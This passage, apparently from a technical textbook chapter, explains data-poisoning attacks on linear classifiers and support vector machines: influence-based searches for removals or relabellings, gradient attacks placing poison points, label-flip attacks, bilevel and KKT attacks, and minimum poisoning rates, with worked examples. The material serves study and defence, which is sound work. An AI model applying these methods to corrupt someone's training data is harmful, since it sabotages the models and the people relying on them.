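A poison point at 5 removes most of the weight w under squared loss but leaves it at 1 under hinge loss. At 11, w is negative under all three losses, and the classifier gets all ten clean points wrong. The sign of w changes at p = 10 in each case. When w is zero, every point scores zero and has the same factor, so each point's pull depends only on its position. The clean points pull with a total of 10 in one direction, and the poison point pulls with p in the other. The logistic and hinge losses reduce the effect of moderately distant poison, but neither can stop a point that is far enough away. Protection against such a point has to come from the features, as with the RBF kernel, which maps every point to a vector of length 1.

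### How well influence predicts retraining

For single points and simple models, the estimate can be very accurate. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in the loss on a test image closely matched the actual changes. For a small convolutional network whose training had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86. With the hinge loss, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing a point, because the hinge consists of two straight lines and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Replacing the hinge with a slightly rounded version, for the influence calculation only, raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95.

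The formula also assumes that one point doesn't change H much, which is doubtful for poison far from the clean data. In the example on the line, with squared loss and a poison point at 5, the formula predicts that w will fall by 3, from 1 to −2, but it actually falls by 0.857, to 0.143. If a defender starts from the poisoned classifier and estimates the effect of removing the point, the formula predicts that w will rise by 0.245, but it actually rises by 0.857. The first estimate is too large by a factor of 3.5 and the second is too small by the same factor, because H omits the poison point's own contribution in the first calculation and includes it in the second.

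Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct the removal estimate in *Rescaled Influence Functions* by dividing it by 1 − h, where the leverage h is the share of the resistance to a point's removal that comes from the point itself. In the example h is 25/35, and 0.245 divided by 10/35 gives the correct 0.857. They tested the correction with logistic regression on five data sets of images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. Plain influence typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version stayed close to the result of retraining. The gap was large when there were few training points per feature and regularisation was weak. Their dog-and-fish data have 2,048 features for 1,800 images, so in some directions there is no resistance from the images.

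In a further test, Rubinstein and Hopkins inserted a mislabelled copy of a test image into a training set of trucks and cars, then estimated how much removing the copy would change the prediction for that image. Plain influence tended to underestimate the change. A defender who ranks points by influence could therefore overlook the poison point that moved the boundary most.

### The fewest removals or relabellings

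Influence estimates can also guide a search for the smallest set of training points whose removal would flip a given prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, estimate how removing each training point would change the predicted probability. They add up the estimates, largest first, until the total is enough to move the prediction across the classification threshold. A second version recalculates the estimates after each pass and looks for a smaller set within the first. For logistic regression on word counts from film reviews, this reduced the average set from 247 reviews to 151.

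In one case, the model wrongly classified as negative a positive review that mentioned sex, drugs and show tunes. Removing just one negative review, about sex, psychology and drugs, from the training data would have corrected the error. The two reviews had little in common beyond their vocabulary, which is what word-count features record.

However, the search often fails. Yang and colleagues found a set for 78% of the film reviews but only 12% of the student essays in another data set. For tweets represented by features from the language model BERT, they found a set for 90% of the test examples, and retraining flipped the prediction for 68%. The search stops as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate can mean that retraining doesn't flip the prediction.

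Relabelling takes fewer points than removal because it changes the logistic gradient more. Removing a training point takes away a pull of 1/(1 + exp(ys)), which is only 0.05 for a point with ys = 3. Relabelling it also adds a pull of 1/(1 + exp(−ys)) in the opposite direction. The two pulls always add up to exactly 1, so relabelling a confidently classified point has a much larger effect than removing it.

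Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) compared the two in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*. The table gives the average number of points each search returned on training data without added noise.

| Data set | Training points | Removals | Relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 440.4 | 67.0 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 636.8 | 138.5 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 411.6 | 49.3 |

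The relabelled points make up between 0.3% and 2% of the training data. When the search returned a set of points to relabel, retraining confirmed the flip for 51% to 87% of test points, depending on the data set and features. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the points "can always flip a prediction". The search also sometimes fails to return a set. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), which bounds the number of label flips by other means, reports that the search produced a set for every test point in only 2 of 15 data sets.

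### Groups of points

Both searches add up the influences of single points as if each acted alone, which can overestimate their combined effect. In the example on the line with squared loss, influence predicts that each copy of a poison point at 2 lowers w by 0.6, so two copies would take w from 1 to −0.2 and reverse the classifier. The first copy actually lowers w by 0.429 and the second by 0.238, which leaves w at 0.333. Reversing the sign takes six copies, so an attacker who relied on the sum would add too few.

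For removals, the summed influences underestimate the change instead. Removing both copies raises w by 0.667, but the summed influences predict a rise of 0.370. Dividing each influence by 1 − h increases the prediction only to 0.476, because this corrects for each point's own resistance but not for the resistance that the copies give each other. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) describes the same tendency to underestimate the effects of both groups and single highly influential points, even in simple models.

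Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of points in a group to the sum of the points' individual influences. For logistic regression, they show that similar points with the same label are redundant, so each added point has less effect than the one before, while similar points with different labels reinforce each other. They also removed groups of similar training points and retrained from scratch, using six combinations of data set and model. The rank correlation between summed influence and the true effect was strong for handwritten digits but close to zero in the hardest cases. Including the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67.

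The effect of removing a random group is easier to predict. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, removed random groups of 30% of the dog-and-fish data. Summed influence ranked the groups by their effect accurately, but predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Multiplying each group's summed estimate by a single factor, which allows for the curvature of the removed points' losses, improved the size predictions to a median R² of 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and weighting them separately raised this to 0.945. The paper compared its predictions with a modified training problem that penalises departures from the original model, so these figures don't measure agreement with full retraining. Poison aimed at one target is likely to resemble the similar groups of Heo and colleagues more than a random sample.

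A single Newton step, which recalculates H without the removed points, gives a more accurate estimate than influence. For the squared loss it is exact. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proves that the Newton step's error is of order kd/n² when k random points are removed from n, with d features. This holds up to logarithmic factors and for k and d well below √n. The gap between the Newton step and influence is larger than that error by a factor of about √(k/d) + √(d/k), so with 100 features and four removed points, influence is roughly five times less accurate, constants aside. But the Newton step needs a new inverse of H for every group of removed points, whereas influence uses the same one throughout, so anyone searching through many possible groups usually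 has to use influence.

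## Support vector machines, whose boundary rests on few points

A support vector machine places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. Only the training points at the edges of that gap, or beyond them on the wrong side, affect the boundary. Poison points placed elsewhere therefore have no effect, however many an attacker adds, but a single well-placed one can move the boundary a long way.

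### The maximum-margin rule

If one linear boundary separates the classes, many others usually do too. The support vector machine picks the one farthest from its nearest training points. Scaling w and b by a positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest points have ys = 1. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest distance goes with the smallest ‖w‖:

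minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point

The usual way to solve this attaches a weight αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and b to zero then gives

w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0

A point with ys above 1 satisfies its constraint strictly, so its weight is zero. The vector w is therefore a weighted sum of the support vectors, which are the points with ys = 1.

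In a one-dimensional example, the negatives are at −3, −2 and −1 and the positives are at 1, 2 and 3. The support vectors are −1 and 1, each with α = 0.5, which gives w = 1, b = 0 and a boundary at 0. The table shows where the boundary moves when an attacker adds negative-labelled points, with the nearest-mean classifier for comparison.

| Added negatives | Maximum-margin boundary | Nearest-mean boundary |
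|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| two at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| one at −100 | 0 | −12.25 |

The point at 0.5 becomes the negative closest to the positives, so the boundary moves to the midpoint between 0.5 and 1. A second copy does not move it further, because the gap stays the same. The point at −100 makes the nearest-mean classifier label all three clean negatives positive, but it has no effect on the support vector machine. The maximum-margin rule does not average over the points that determine the boundary. The poison at 0.5 and the clean positive at 1 each have α = 8, sixteen times the weight of the original support vectors, and the other five points have zero weight.

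In two dimensions, a single point can also turn the boundary. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with two drawings of the same two-class data set, in which changing one training sample, but not its label, produces a very different boundary. For example, with positives at (1, 0) and (2, 2) and negatives at (−1, 0) and (−2, −2), the boundary is the vertical axis, and the point at (2, 2) has zero weight. If the attacker moves that point to (−1, 1) and leaves its label positive, the solution becomes w = (1, 2) with b = 0. The boundary turns by 63 degrees, and all four training points are still on their correct sides, but an input at (1, −1) changes from positive to negative.

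### The soft margin and the cap C

The rule above, called the hard margin, has no solution if the classes overlap. One negative at 1.5 in the example on the line is enough to cause this. The soft margin allows violations at a price:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢ)

The sum is the total hinge loss, and the constant C sets its importance relative to a wide margin. In the solution, C is also the largest weight that any point can have, so 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C. This sorts the training points into three groups:

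| Group | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | α = 0 | ys > 1, beyond the margin |
| Margin support vectors | 0 < α < C | ys = 1, exactly on the margin |
| Error support vectors | α = C | ys < 1, inside the margin or misclassified |

With C = 1 and one negative added at 0.5, the example on the line has the solution w = 2/3 and b = −1/3, which puts the boundary at 0.5 instead of 0.75. The poison point and the clean positive at 1 are both error support vectors with α = 1, although the classifier still labels the clean positive correctly (ys = 1/3). The points at −1 and 2 are margin support vectors with α = 1/18 each, and the other three are reserve points.

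The cap applies to each point separately, so an attacker can get around it by adding copies. A second negative at 0.5 moves the boundary to 1.25, past the clean positive at 1, which the classifier then gets wrong. A third copy has no further effect. In this example, repeating the point doesn't move the hard-margin boundary any further, and two copies move the soft-margin boundary further than any number of copies move the hard-margin one.

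C also limits only the weight α, so with a linear kernel a sufficiently distant point can still overpower the clean data. In the example, one negative-labelled point at 9 or farther right reduces w to zero, and the classifier then labels every input negative. This happens for every value of C, because all the weights can shrink or grow in proportion. A kernel with bounded values prevents a point from overpowering the clean data through distance alone. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) cites results from robust statistics that bound the influence of a small change in the data under such a kernel.

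Lowering C strengthens regularisation by giving the penalty on ‖w‖² more relative weight. In the example, lowering C from 1 to 0.1 gains nothing, because with one poison point at 0.5 the boundary is at 0.5 for both values. Studies of regularisation under attack have had mixed results. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that attacks designed for a fixed regularisation setting make classifiers look more fragile than they are, since a defender would retune the setting on the poisoned data. They tested this on logistic regression. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that when the defender tunes on a trusted validation set, the chosen regularisation grows with the fraction of poison and then levels off. Very strong regularisation resisted the attack but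 lowered accuracy on clean data, and a setting tuned on clean data could do harm once poison was present.

In a counterexample from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), one attack against a defence that discards high-loss training points at first became more effective as regularisation increased. The paper suggests that a strongly regularised model cannot easily fit both the poison and the clean data, and that it makes more errors when it fits the clean data badly.

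### The best position for a poison point

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to find a damaging position by following a gradient. The attacker fixes the poison point's label y_c and searches for its position x_c. To measure the damage, the attacker uses a validation set, a separate sample of correctly labelled points, and maximises its total hinge loss:

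L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_v·s(v)), summed over the validation points v

Here s(v) is the score of v after training on both the clean data and the poison point. The survey by Miller and colleagues describes the objective as the validation error rate, but the attack uses the hinge loss instead, for the same reason that training does.

With a kernel, the score is

s(v) = Σαⱼyⱼk(xⱼ, v) + α_c·y_c·k(x_c, v) + b

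where the sum covers the clean training points. Moving x_c changes this score directly, through k(x_c, v). It also changes the score indirectly, because training responds with new weights αⱼ and a new b. The difficulty is to predict this response without retraining for every possible move.

The conditions for an optimal solution make the prediction possible. If the move is small enough, no point changes group. Reserve points keep the weight 0 and error support vectors keep the weight C, which leaves only b and the weights of the margin support vectors free to change. Suppose the poison point is itself an error support vector, so α_c = C. Each margin support vector xᵢ has to stay on the margin, so its score can't change:

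Σyⱼ·Δαⱼ·k(xⱼ, xᵢ) + Δb + C·y_c·Δk(x_c, xᵢ) = 0

The weights must also stay in balance, so Σyⱼ·Δαⱼ = 0. Both sums now cover only the margin support vectors. If there are m of them, this makes m + 1 linear equations for m + 1 unknowns, and solving them gives every Δαⱼ and Δb. The change in the score of a validation point is then

Δs(v) = C·y_c·Δk(x_c, v) + Σyⱼ·Δαⱼ·k(xⱼ, v) + Δb

and L changes by −Σy_v·Δs(v), summed over the validation points with y_v·s(v) < 1. (The gradient formula printed in the paper lacks this minus sign.) If the poison point is a reserve point, its weight is zero, the gradient vanishes and the search has nothing to follow.

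### One step of the attack by hand

The clean training set has two positives at (1, 0) and two negatives at (−1, 0), and C = 1. The attacker adds a negative-labelled point at (1, 0.5) and uses a single validation point, a positive at (0.8, 1). Training on all five points gives w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0, so the validation point scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The poison point is an error support vector, and the four clean points are on the margin.

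Moving the poisoned point 0.1 to the right lowers the validation score by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. But the combined weight of the two positives rises by 0.05, as does that of the two negatives, which raises the score by 0.08 and cancels the attacker's gain. Moving the poisoned point 0.1 upwards lowers the score by 0.1, and the weights of the clean points don't change because their second feature is zero. The gradient therefore points straight up, in the direction in which the clean data do not vary.

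| Poison position | w | Score of the poison | Score of the validation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1.41) | (1, −1.41) | −1 | −0.61 |
| (1, 2) | (1, −1) | −1 | −0.2 |
| (1, 4) | (1, −0.5) | −1 | 0.3 |

The damage is greatest at a height of √2 ≈ 1.41, where the poison point reaches the margin on the negative side. Beyond that height it is a margin support vector, and its weight falls as it moves away. At a height of 4, the attack does no more damage than at 0.5. Someone who calculated the gradient at (1, 0.5) and took one large step to (1, 4), assuming that the groups stayed the same, would expect a validation score of −3.2, but the actual score is 0.3.

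Biggio and colleagues avoid this by taking many small steps of fixed length. They start from a copy of a point in the class under attack, with its label flipped, and update the support vector machine incrementally after every step. The search ends when a step raises the validation loss by no more than a set amount.

### Why the attack works with kernels

The poison point enters these equations only through kernel values, so the attacker needs only the derivatives of those values with respect to x_c. For the linear kernel, the derivative of k(xᵢ, x_c) is xᵢ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−(γ/2)‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, the derivative is γ·k(xᵢ, x_c)·(xᵢ − x_c). This vector points from the poison point towards xᵢ and is almost zero when the two are far apart.

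Both derivatives are vectors in input space, so the 2012 attack can move the input itself without using φ. Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed the poison in the kernel's feature space, and an attacker generally can't turn such a point back into an input. With images, the attacker can use the resulting pixel values directly, but with spam, the attacker would still have to write an email with the required features, a problem that Biggio and colleagues leave open.

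### Two Gaussian clouds and three pairs of digits

In their two-dimensional experiment, Biggio and colleagues drew 25 training points and 500 validation points per class from Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), each with variance 0.6 in both directions. They set C = 1, flipped the label of one positive point to negative and used the search to move it. To check the result, they mapped the damage across a square from −5 to 5 by training a separate support vector machine with the poison point at each position.

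With the linear kernel, the loss kept growing as the poisoned point moved outward, so the point was confined to a square from −4 to 4 on each axis. The search ended in one of the square's corners. With the Gaussian kernel, it stopped inside the map at a good local maximum, which was also the point of highest classification error in the area. In both runs, the gradient led to a point useful to the attacker, but a two-dimensional map of one sample is weak evidence of how often the search gets stuck.

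The better-known result comes from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. Biggio and colleagues trained linear support vector machines with C = 1 to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set 500. In the runs they present, one poison image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search for each poison image started from a mislabelled digit, which did much less damage than the final image. As the search progressed, the image came to look more like its false label. The 7 labelled as a 1 acquired a straighter lower stroke, the 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder at the bottom, and the 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise around it.

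### How far the digit result can be trusted

The single-point result depends heavily on restarting the attack from different images, which the 2012 paper doesn't mention. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a chapter that repeats the experiment, reports that each single-point attack was the best of five runs from different starting images. Without restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data, or roughly four to six images instead of one, to reach an error of 15–20%. The survey by Miller and colleagues reports the single-point figures without mentioning the restarts.

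A real attacker could also restart the search and keep the best result, so selection doesn't invalidate the attack. But the single-point result is a favourable case, and the averages over repeated runs varied widely. The training sets were also tiny. With 100 images and 784 features, there are hundreds of directions in which no clean image offsets the poisoned point's effect, and a thousand times as many images would leave far fewer. The experiment didn't test larger training sets, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect fades.

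The attacker in these experiments also knew the complete training set, the features, the kernel and C, and chose the label of the poison. Biggio and colleagues present this white-box attack as a worst case, and the 2014 chapter still leaves attacks designed on a substitute training set to future work. They also note that an attacker may not control the label in practice, because spam filters often take their labels from users.

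Miller and colleagues list a different limitation, that the attack maximises the loss under the constraint that the poison doesn't alter which training points are support vectors. They expect more damage if this set could change. The 2012 paper does describe its small steps as a way to preserve the groups, but it assumes fixed groups only to calculate each gradient. It then retrains the classifier with the poison in its new position, so points can change group between steps, and the reported errors come from fully trained classifiers. The existing search therefore allows such changes, though a better one might still find more harmful positions.

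The survey also notes that an attacker who doesn't know C can't be sure that the poison will become a support vector, and may then need many more points. This concern applies more to poison with a plausible label than to mislabelled poison. If a poison point has zero weight, training without it gives the same classifier, so the clean classifier already places the point beyond the margin on the side of its label. A point on the wrong side of the clean boundary therefore always becomes a support vector, whatever the value of C, but an attacker who doesn't know C can't predict how far it will move the boundary. In the example on the line, a negative at 0.5 moves the boundary to 0.5 if C is 1 and to 0.75 if C is 8 or more.

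### Early attacks that only flipped labels

Some attackers can change labels but not features. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues mention collaborative spam filters, where someone with an account can mislabel their own mail, and PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts users to confirm its decisions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already shown in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) that this kind of attack can subvert a support vector machine. They proposed correcting the kernel matrix (the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points) to make training more robust.

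Finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is a hard combinatorial problem. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert searched exhaustively for the best 20 flips among 300 labels and gave up after a month on a 12-core computer (*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, 2012). Their faster method, ALFA, looks for flipped labels that have a high loss under the original classifier but a low loss under the classifier trained on them. It alternates between fitting a boundary and choosing labels until neither changes much. This took about three seconds for 300 points.

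On two artificial data sets with 100 training points each, flipping 20 labels chosen by ALFA raised the error of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel from 3.2% to 32.4% on the first set and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the second. The boundary of a linear machine on the second set turned by almost 90 degrees. Flipping 20 random labels hardly changed the error. Flipping the labels nearest the boundary was the least effective strategy, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the soft margin's tolerance of violations.

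They also measured how many labels an attacker has to flip before the classifier does no better than guessing. The table gives this number as a percentage of the 200 training labels for three of their ten real data sets.

| Data set and kernel | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype, linear | 37.0 | 74.4 | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| covtype, Gaussian | 6.6 | 55.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
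| letter, linear | 40.2 | 82.6 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| letter, Gaussian | 31.0 | 84.4 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| satimage, linear | 45.4 | 70.3 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
| satimage, Gaussian | 41.8 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

With the Gaussian kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets. With the linear kernel, it clearly needed the fewest on only four at this training size, and the much simpler strategy of flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary did better on another four. The paper's statement that ALFA flips fewer labels than the other strategies with both kernels is therefore too strong.

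The Gaussian machines were easier to corrupt than the linear ones, although their kernel limits the influence of any one point. Xiao and colleagues explain that training points are sparser in the Gaussian kernel's feature space, so each label has more effect on the boundary near it. This advantage for the attacker shrank as the training set grew. On covtype, ALFA had to flip 1.4% of the labels against the Gaussian kernel with 100 training points (between one and two labels) and 3.9% with 300 (about twelve). Against the linear kernel, the percentage stayed roughly constant on most data sets, so the number of flips grew roughly in proportion to the training set.

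## Choosing many poison points by optimisation

The gradient attack on support vector machines improves one poison point at a time. An attacker who can add fifty points has a harder problem, because the effect of each point depends on where the other forty-nine are. In the Spambase dataset, which has 57 features, placing fifty points means choosing 2,850 numbers.

### Two nested optimisations

Let P be the set of poison points, with θ again standing for w and b together. Training chooses

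θ̂(P) = the θ that minimises L_clean(θ) + L_P(θ)

where L_clean and L_P are the total losses on the clean points and on the poison points. The attacker chooses

P = the set that maximises A(θ̂(P))

where A measures how well the trained classifier suits the attacker. For an indiscriminate attack, A can be the loss on a validation set. For a single target point, it can be the target's score for the wrong class. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, also charge the attacker for the size of the manipulation, which favours small changes.

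The attacker has to train a classifier to evaluate each candidate set, because A depends on P only through θ̂. Mei and Zhu note that nested problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time.

A search that follows gradients can also miss the best poison point. Take the earlier example with five positive points at 1, five negative points at −1, squared loss and b fixed at zero. A negative-labelled poison point at p gives w = (10 − p)/(10 + p²), and the attacker wants w as low as possible. A search that starts at p = 1 moves right and ends at about 20.5, where w is −0.024 and the classifier gets every clean point wrong. A search that starts at p = −1 moves left, and w falls from 1 towards zero but never reaches it, so the clean points stay correctly classified however long the search runs. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable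 Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes such bad local optima as a frequent problem for gradient-based poisoning.

A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for standard training that is both sound and complete, meaning that it certifies a classifier if and only if no permitted attack succeeds. Approximate answers can also carry guarantees. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), the attacker's choices have diminishing returns as the set grows, so greedy selection, which takes the most useful option at each step, comes with a guarantee on its result.

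### Differentiating through training

Mei and Zhu replace the inner optimisation with the condition that holds at its end, a total gradient of zero. If a poison point moves by a small Δx, the gradient at the old θ̂ changes by MΔx, where M contains the derivatives of the poison point's gradient with respect to its position. By the same reasoning as for the influence formula, training responds with

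Δθ = −H⁻¹MΔx

H contains the second derivatives of the total loss, including the loss on the poison. In the example on the line, with the poison point at 1, the formula gives Δw = −0.24Δp. Moving the point 0.1 to the right should therefore lower w by 0.024, and retraining confirms this. The attacker then moves the poison in small steps, as in the attack on support vector machines.

Mei and Zhu demonstrated this on 1,600 wines with 11 features each. The attacker could change the features of every training point and wanted a support vector machine that seemed to judge quality by alcohol content alone. The optimised attack reached the target weights with squared feature changes totalling 370. A simpler method, which moved each point to the nearest place where the target classifier had zero hinge loss on it, needed a total of 515. On Spambase, making logistic regression ignore the word "credit"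 took a total of 232, compared with 390 for setting that feature to zero in every email. But an attacker who can edit the whole training set is much more powerful than an outsider who adds a few points.

The formula requires a convex loss and a fully trained classifier. Inverting H also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoid the inverse by differentiating the training steps themselves. Each step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is the total gradient. If Jₜ is the derivative of θₜ with respect to the poison point's position, then

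Jₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Jₜ − ηMₜ

where I is the identity matrix. When training converges, J settles at −H⁻¹M, as before. But the attacker can stop after a fixed number of steps, and Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200. They work backwards from the last step and recover each earlier θ by undoing the update, which saves storing the whole training history.

This made it possible to optimise poison directly against small neural networks. With 100 clean Spambase emails, poison making up 15% of the whole training set raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. An attacker can also use the method to cause a particular mistake, such as classifying 8s as 3s. This was tested on a logistic regression model that classified the digits 0 to 9 and was trained on 1,000 images. Adding up to 40 poison images raised the error on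 8s from about 20% to about 50%, while the error on 3s rose only slightly.

### A min-max problem in place of the nested one

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the damage of an indiscriminate attack instead of calculating it exactly. Losses are never negative, so

L_clean(θ̂) ≤ L_clean(θ̂) + L_P(θ̂)

The right-hand side is the quantity that training minimises. If the attacker tries to maximise it, the two optimisations have the same objective and pull it in opposite directions. With k poison points, its value can't exceed

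the minimum over θ of L_clean(θ) + k × (the largest loss that a permitted point can have under θ)

For a linear classifier with a convex loss, this problem is convex in θ, so it has no poor local minima. An algorithm can alternate between finding the permitted point with the largest loss and adjusting θ in response. The points it finds form a candidate attack. Steinhardt and colleagues report that this attack often nearly matches the bound.

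The bound can be loose because it includes the poison's own loss. In the example on the line, with the hinge loss and one poison point allowed between −5 and 5, the bound on the average clean loss is 0.6, although no permitted point causes any clean loss. If the attacker can place the point as far out as 11, the bound is 1.1, and a negative-labelled point at 11 causes a clean loss of 1.09. Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that training and test losses are close and that outliers among the clean data have little effect on the classifier. The approach doesn't extend to attacks on a single target point, because the training loss doesn't include the target's loss.

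### Fixing the wanted classifier first

An attacker can also start from the result. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* first looks for decoy parameters θ*, which have a high test error but a low training loss, and then for poison points that make training produce them. At θ*, the gradients have to balance:

sum of the clean gradients at θ* + sum of the poison gradients at θ* = 0

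Regularisation adds a term to this condition. With a convex loss, any θ* that satisfies the condition minimises the total loss, so the attacker can test a set of poison points without training a classifier. This method is called the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum.

Suppose the attacker of the ten points on the line wants logistic regression to settle at w = −1. The clean points' gradients at that weight add up to −7.31, so the poison points' gradients must add up to 7.31. A negative-labelled poison point at p contributes p/(1 + exp(p)), which is at most 0.278, at p ≈ 1.28. The attacker therefore needs at least 27 poison points, for instance 27 copies at 1.03. Moving them further out doesn't help, because a classifier with w = −1 already classifies a negative-labelled point at 5 correctly and with confidence, so its gradient is small.

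For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, the 2018 paper proves that two distinct positions are enough, with repeated copies at each. With the hinge loss, this is because every poison point that violates the margin contributes −yx to the gradient in w, so placing copies at the average position of each class's poison points has the same effect as scattering them.

Suya and colleagues' algorithm moves the classifier towards the wanted one by adding one poison point at a time. In each round, it trains on the current data, finds the point whose loss differs most between the current classifier and the wanted one, and adds that point to the data. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they prove that the largest such difference shrinks at least as fast as a constant times log(T)/T, where T is the number of poison points added.

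They also derive a minimum number of points. If training is to prefer θ* to some other θ, the poison has to make up for the extra clean loss of θ*. Leaving out regularisation, this requires

k ≥ (L_clean(θ*) − L_clean(θ)) / (the largest value of ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*) at any permitted point)

In one test, the attacker wanted a support vector machine trained on 15,682 census records to classify a group of low-income people as high-income. The algorithm used 1,866 poison points, and any attack would need at least 1,667 to produce the same classifier. For a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s with a target error of 5%, it used 1,737 points, but the lower bound was only 874, so an attack that uses fewer points may exist. The KKT attack was about as good at raising the overall error of support vector machines, but much worse against logistic regression, where its search is no longer convex.

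### Classifiers out of reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn the balance condition into a minimum poisoning rate. Let ḡ be the average clean gradient at the wanted w. For logistic regression, the minimum is

τ = max(0, w·ḡ/0.278)

The product w·ḡ is the slope of the average clean loss as all scores grow by the same factor. If it is positive, the wanted classifier makes serious mistakes on clean data, and the clean points pull its scores towards zero. The poison has to push the scores away from zero to balance this. Only poison points that the wanted classifier gets right do so, and each contributes at most 0.278. In the example, τ = 0.731/0.278 ≈ 2.63, which again means 27 poison points for ten clean ones.

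If w·ḡ is negative, the poison has to pull the scores down, and the pull of a misclassified point grows without limit as the point moves farther away. w·ḡ is always negative when the wanted classifier gets every clean point right. An attacker who only needs to move the boundary past one target point, without misclassifying any clean training points, therefore faces no minimum poisoning rate. The formula is exact for a linear classifier with no separate bias and no limits on feature values. Otherwise τ is a lower bound, and the attacker may need more poison.

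The threshold τ depends on w itself, not only on the boundary. With w = −0.015, the classifier on the line has the same boundary and makes the same mistakes as with w = −1, but τ falls to 0.027 and a single poison point at 11 is enough. But if the features are limited so that no poison point can lie beyond 2, an attacker needs at least six such points to reverse the classifier, however small its weights.

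Whether there is a threshold also depends on the type of label. Lu and colleagues show that in least-squares regression, where the attacker can choose any number as a label, the attacker can reach any parameters at any positive poisoning rate. A least-squares classifier with labels of ±1 does have a threshold. In the example, reaching w = −1 takes 80 poison points, all at 0.5.

To test the threshold, Lu and colleagues used a method called Gradient Canceling, which moves poison points until the gradients balance. On a small two-dimensional data set, it reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to zero only when the poisoning rate reached τ. On ten-digit images, they chose parameters that lowered accuracy by 70.9 percentage points, with τ = 1.15, more poison than clean data. Yet much less poison already did most of the damage:

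| Poisoning rate | Loss of accuracy, any pixel values | Loss of accuracy, pixels within the clean range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.8 points | 11.3 points |
| 10% | 63.8 points | 26.8 points |
| 100% | 67.0 points | 29.0 points |

So τ indicates when an attacker can reproduce a classifier exactly, but not how much harm a smaller amount of poison can do. Its value here also comes from the two-class formula. Lu and colleagues' bound for ten classes is about a quarter as large, and they found it less useful for prediction. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, more than half of the damage depended on pixel values that no clean image has.

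Targeted attacks are also harder on some targets than on others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success over random targets hides how weak an attack is in the hardest cases. They predict which targets are easy or hard to poison using only information from the clean model.

### A heuristic that skips the nested problem

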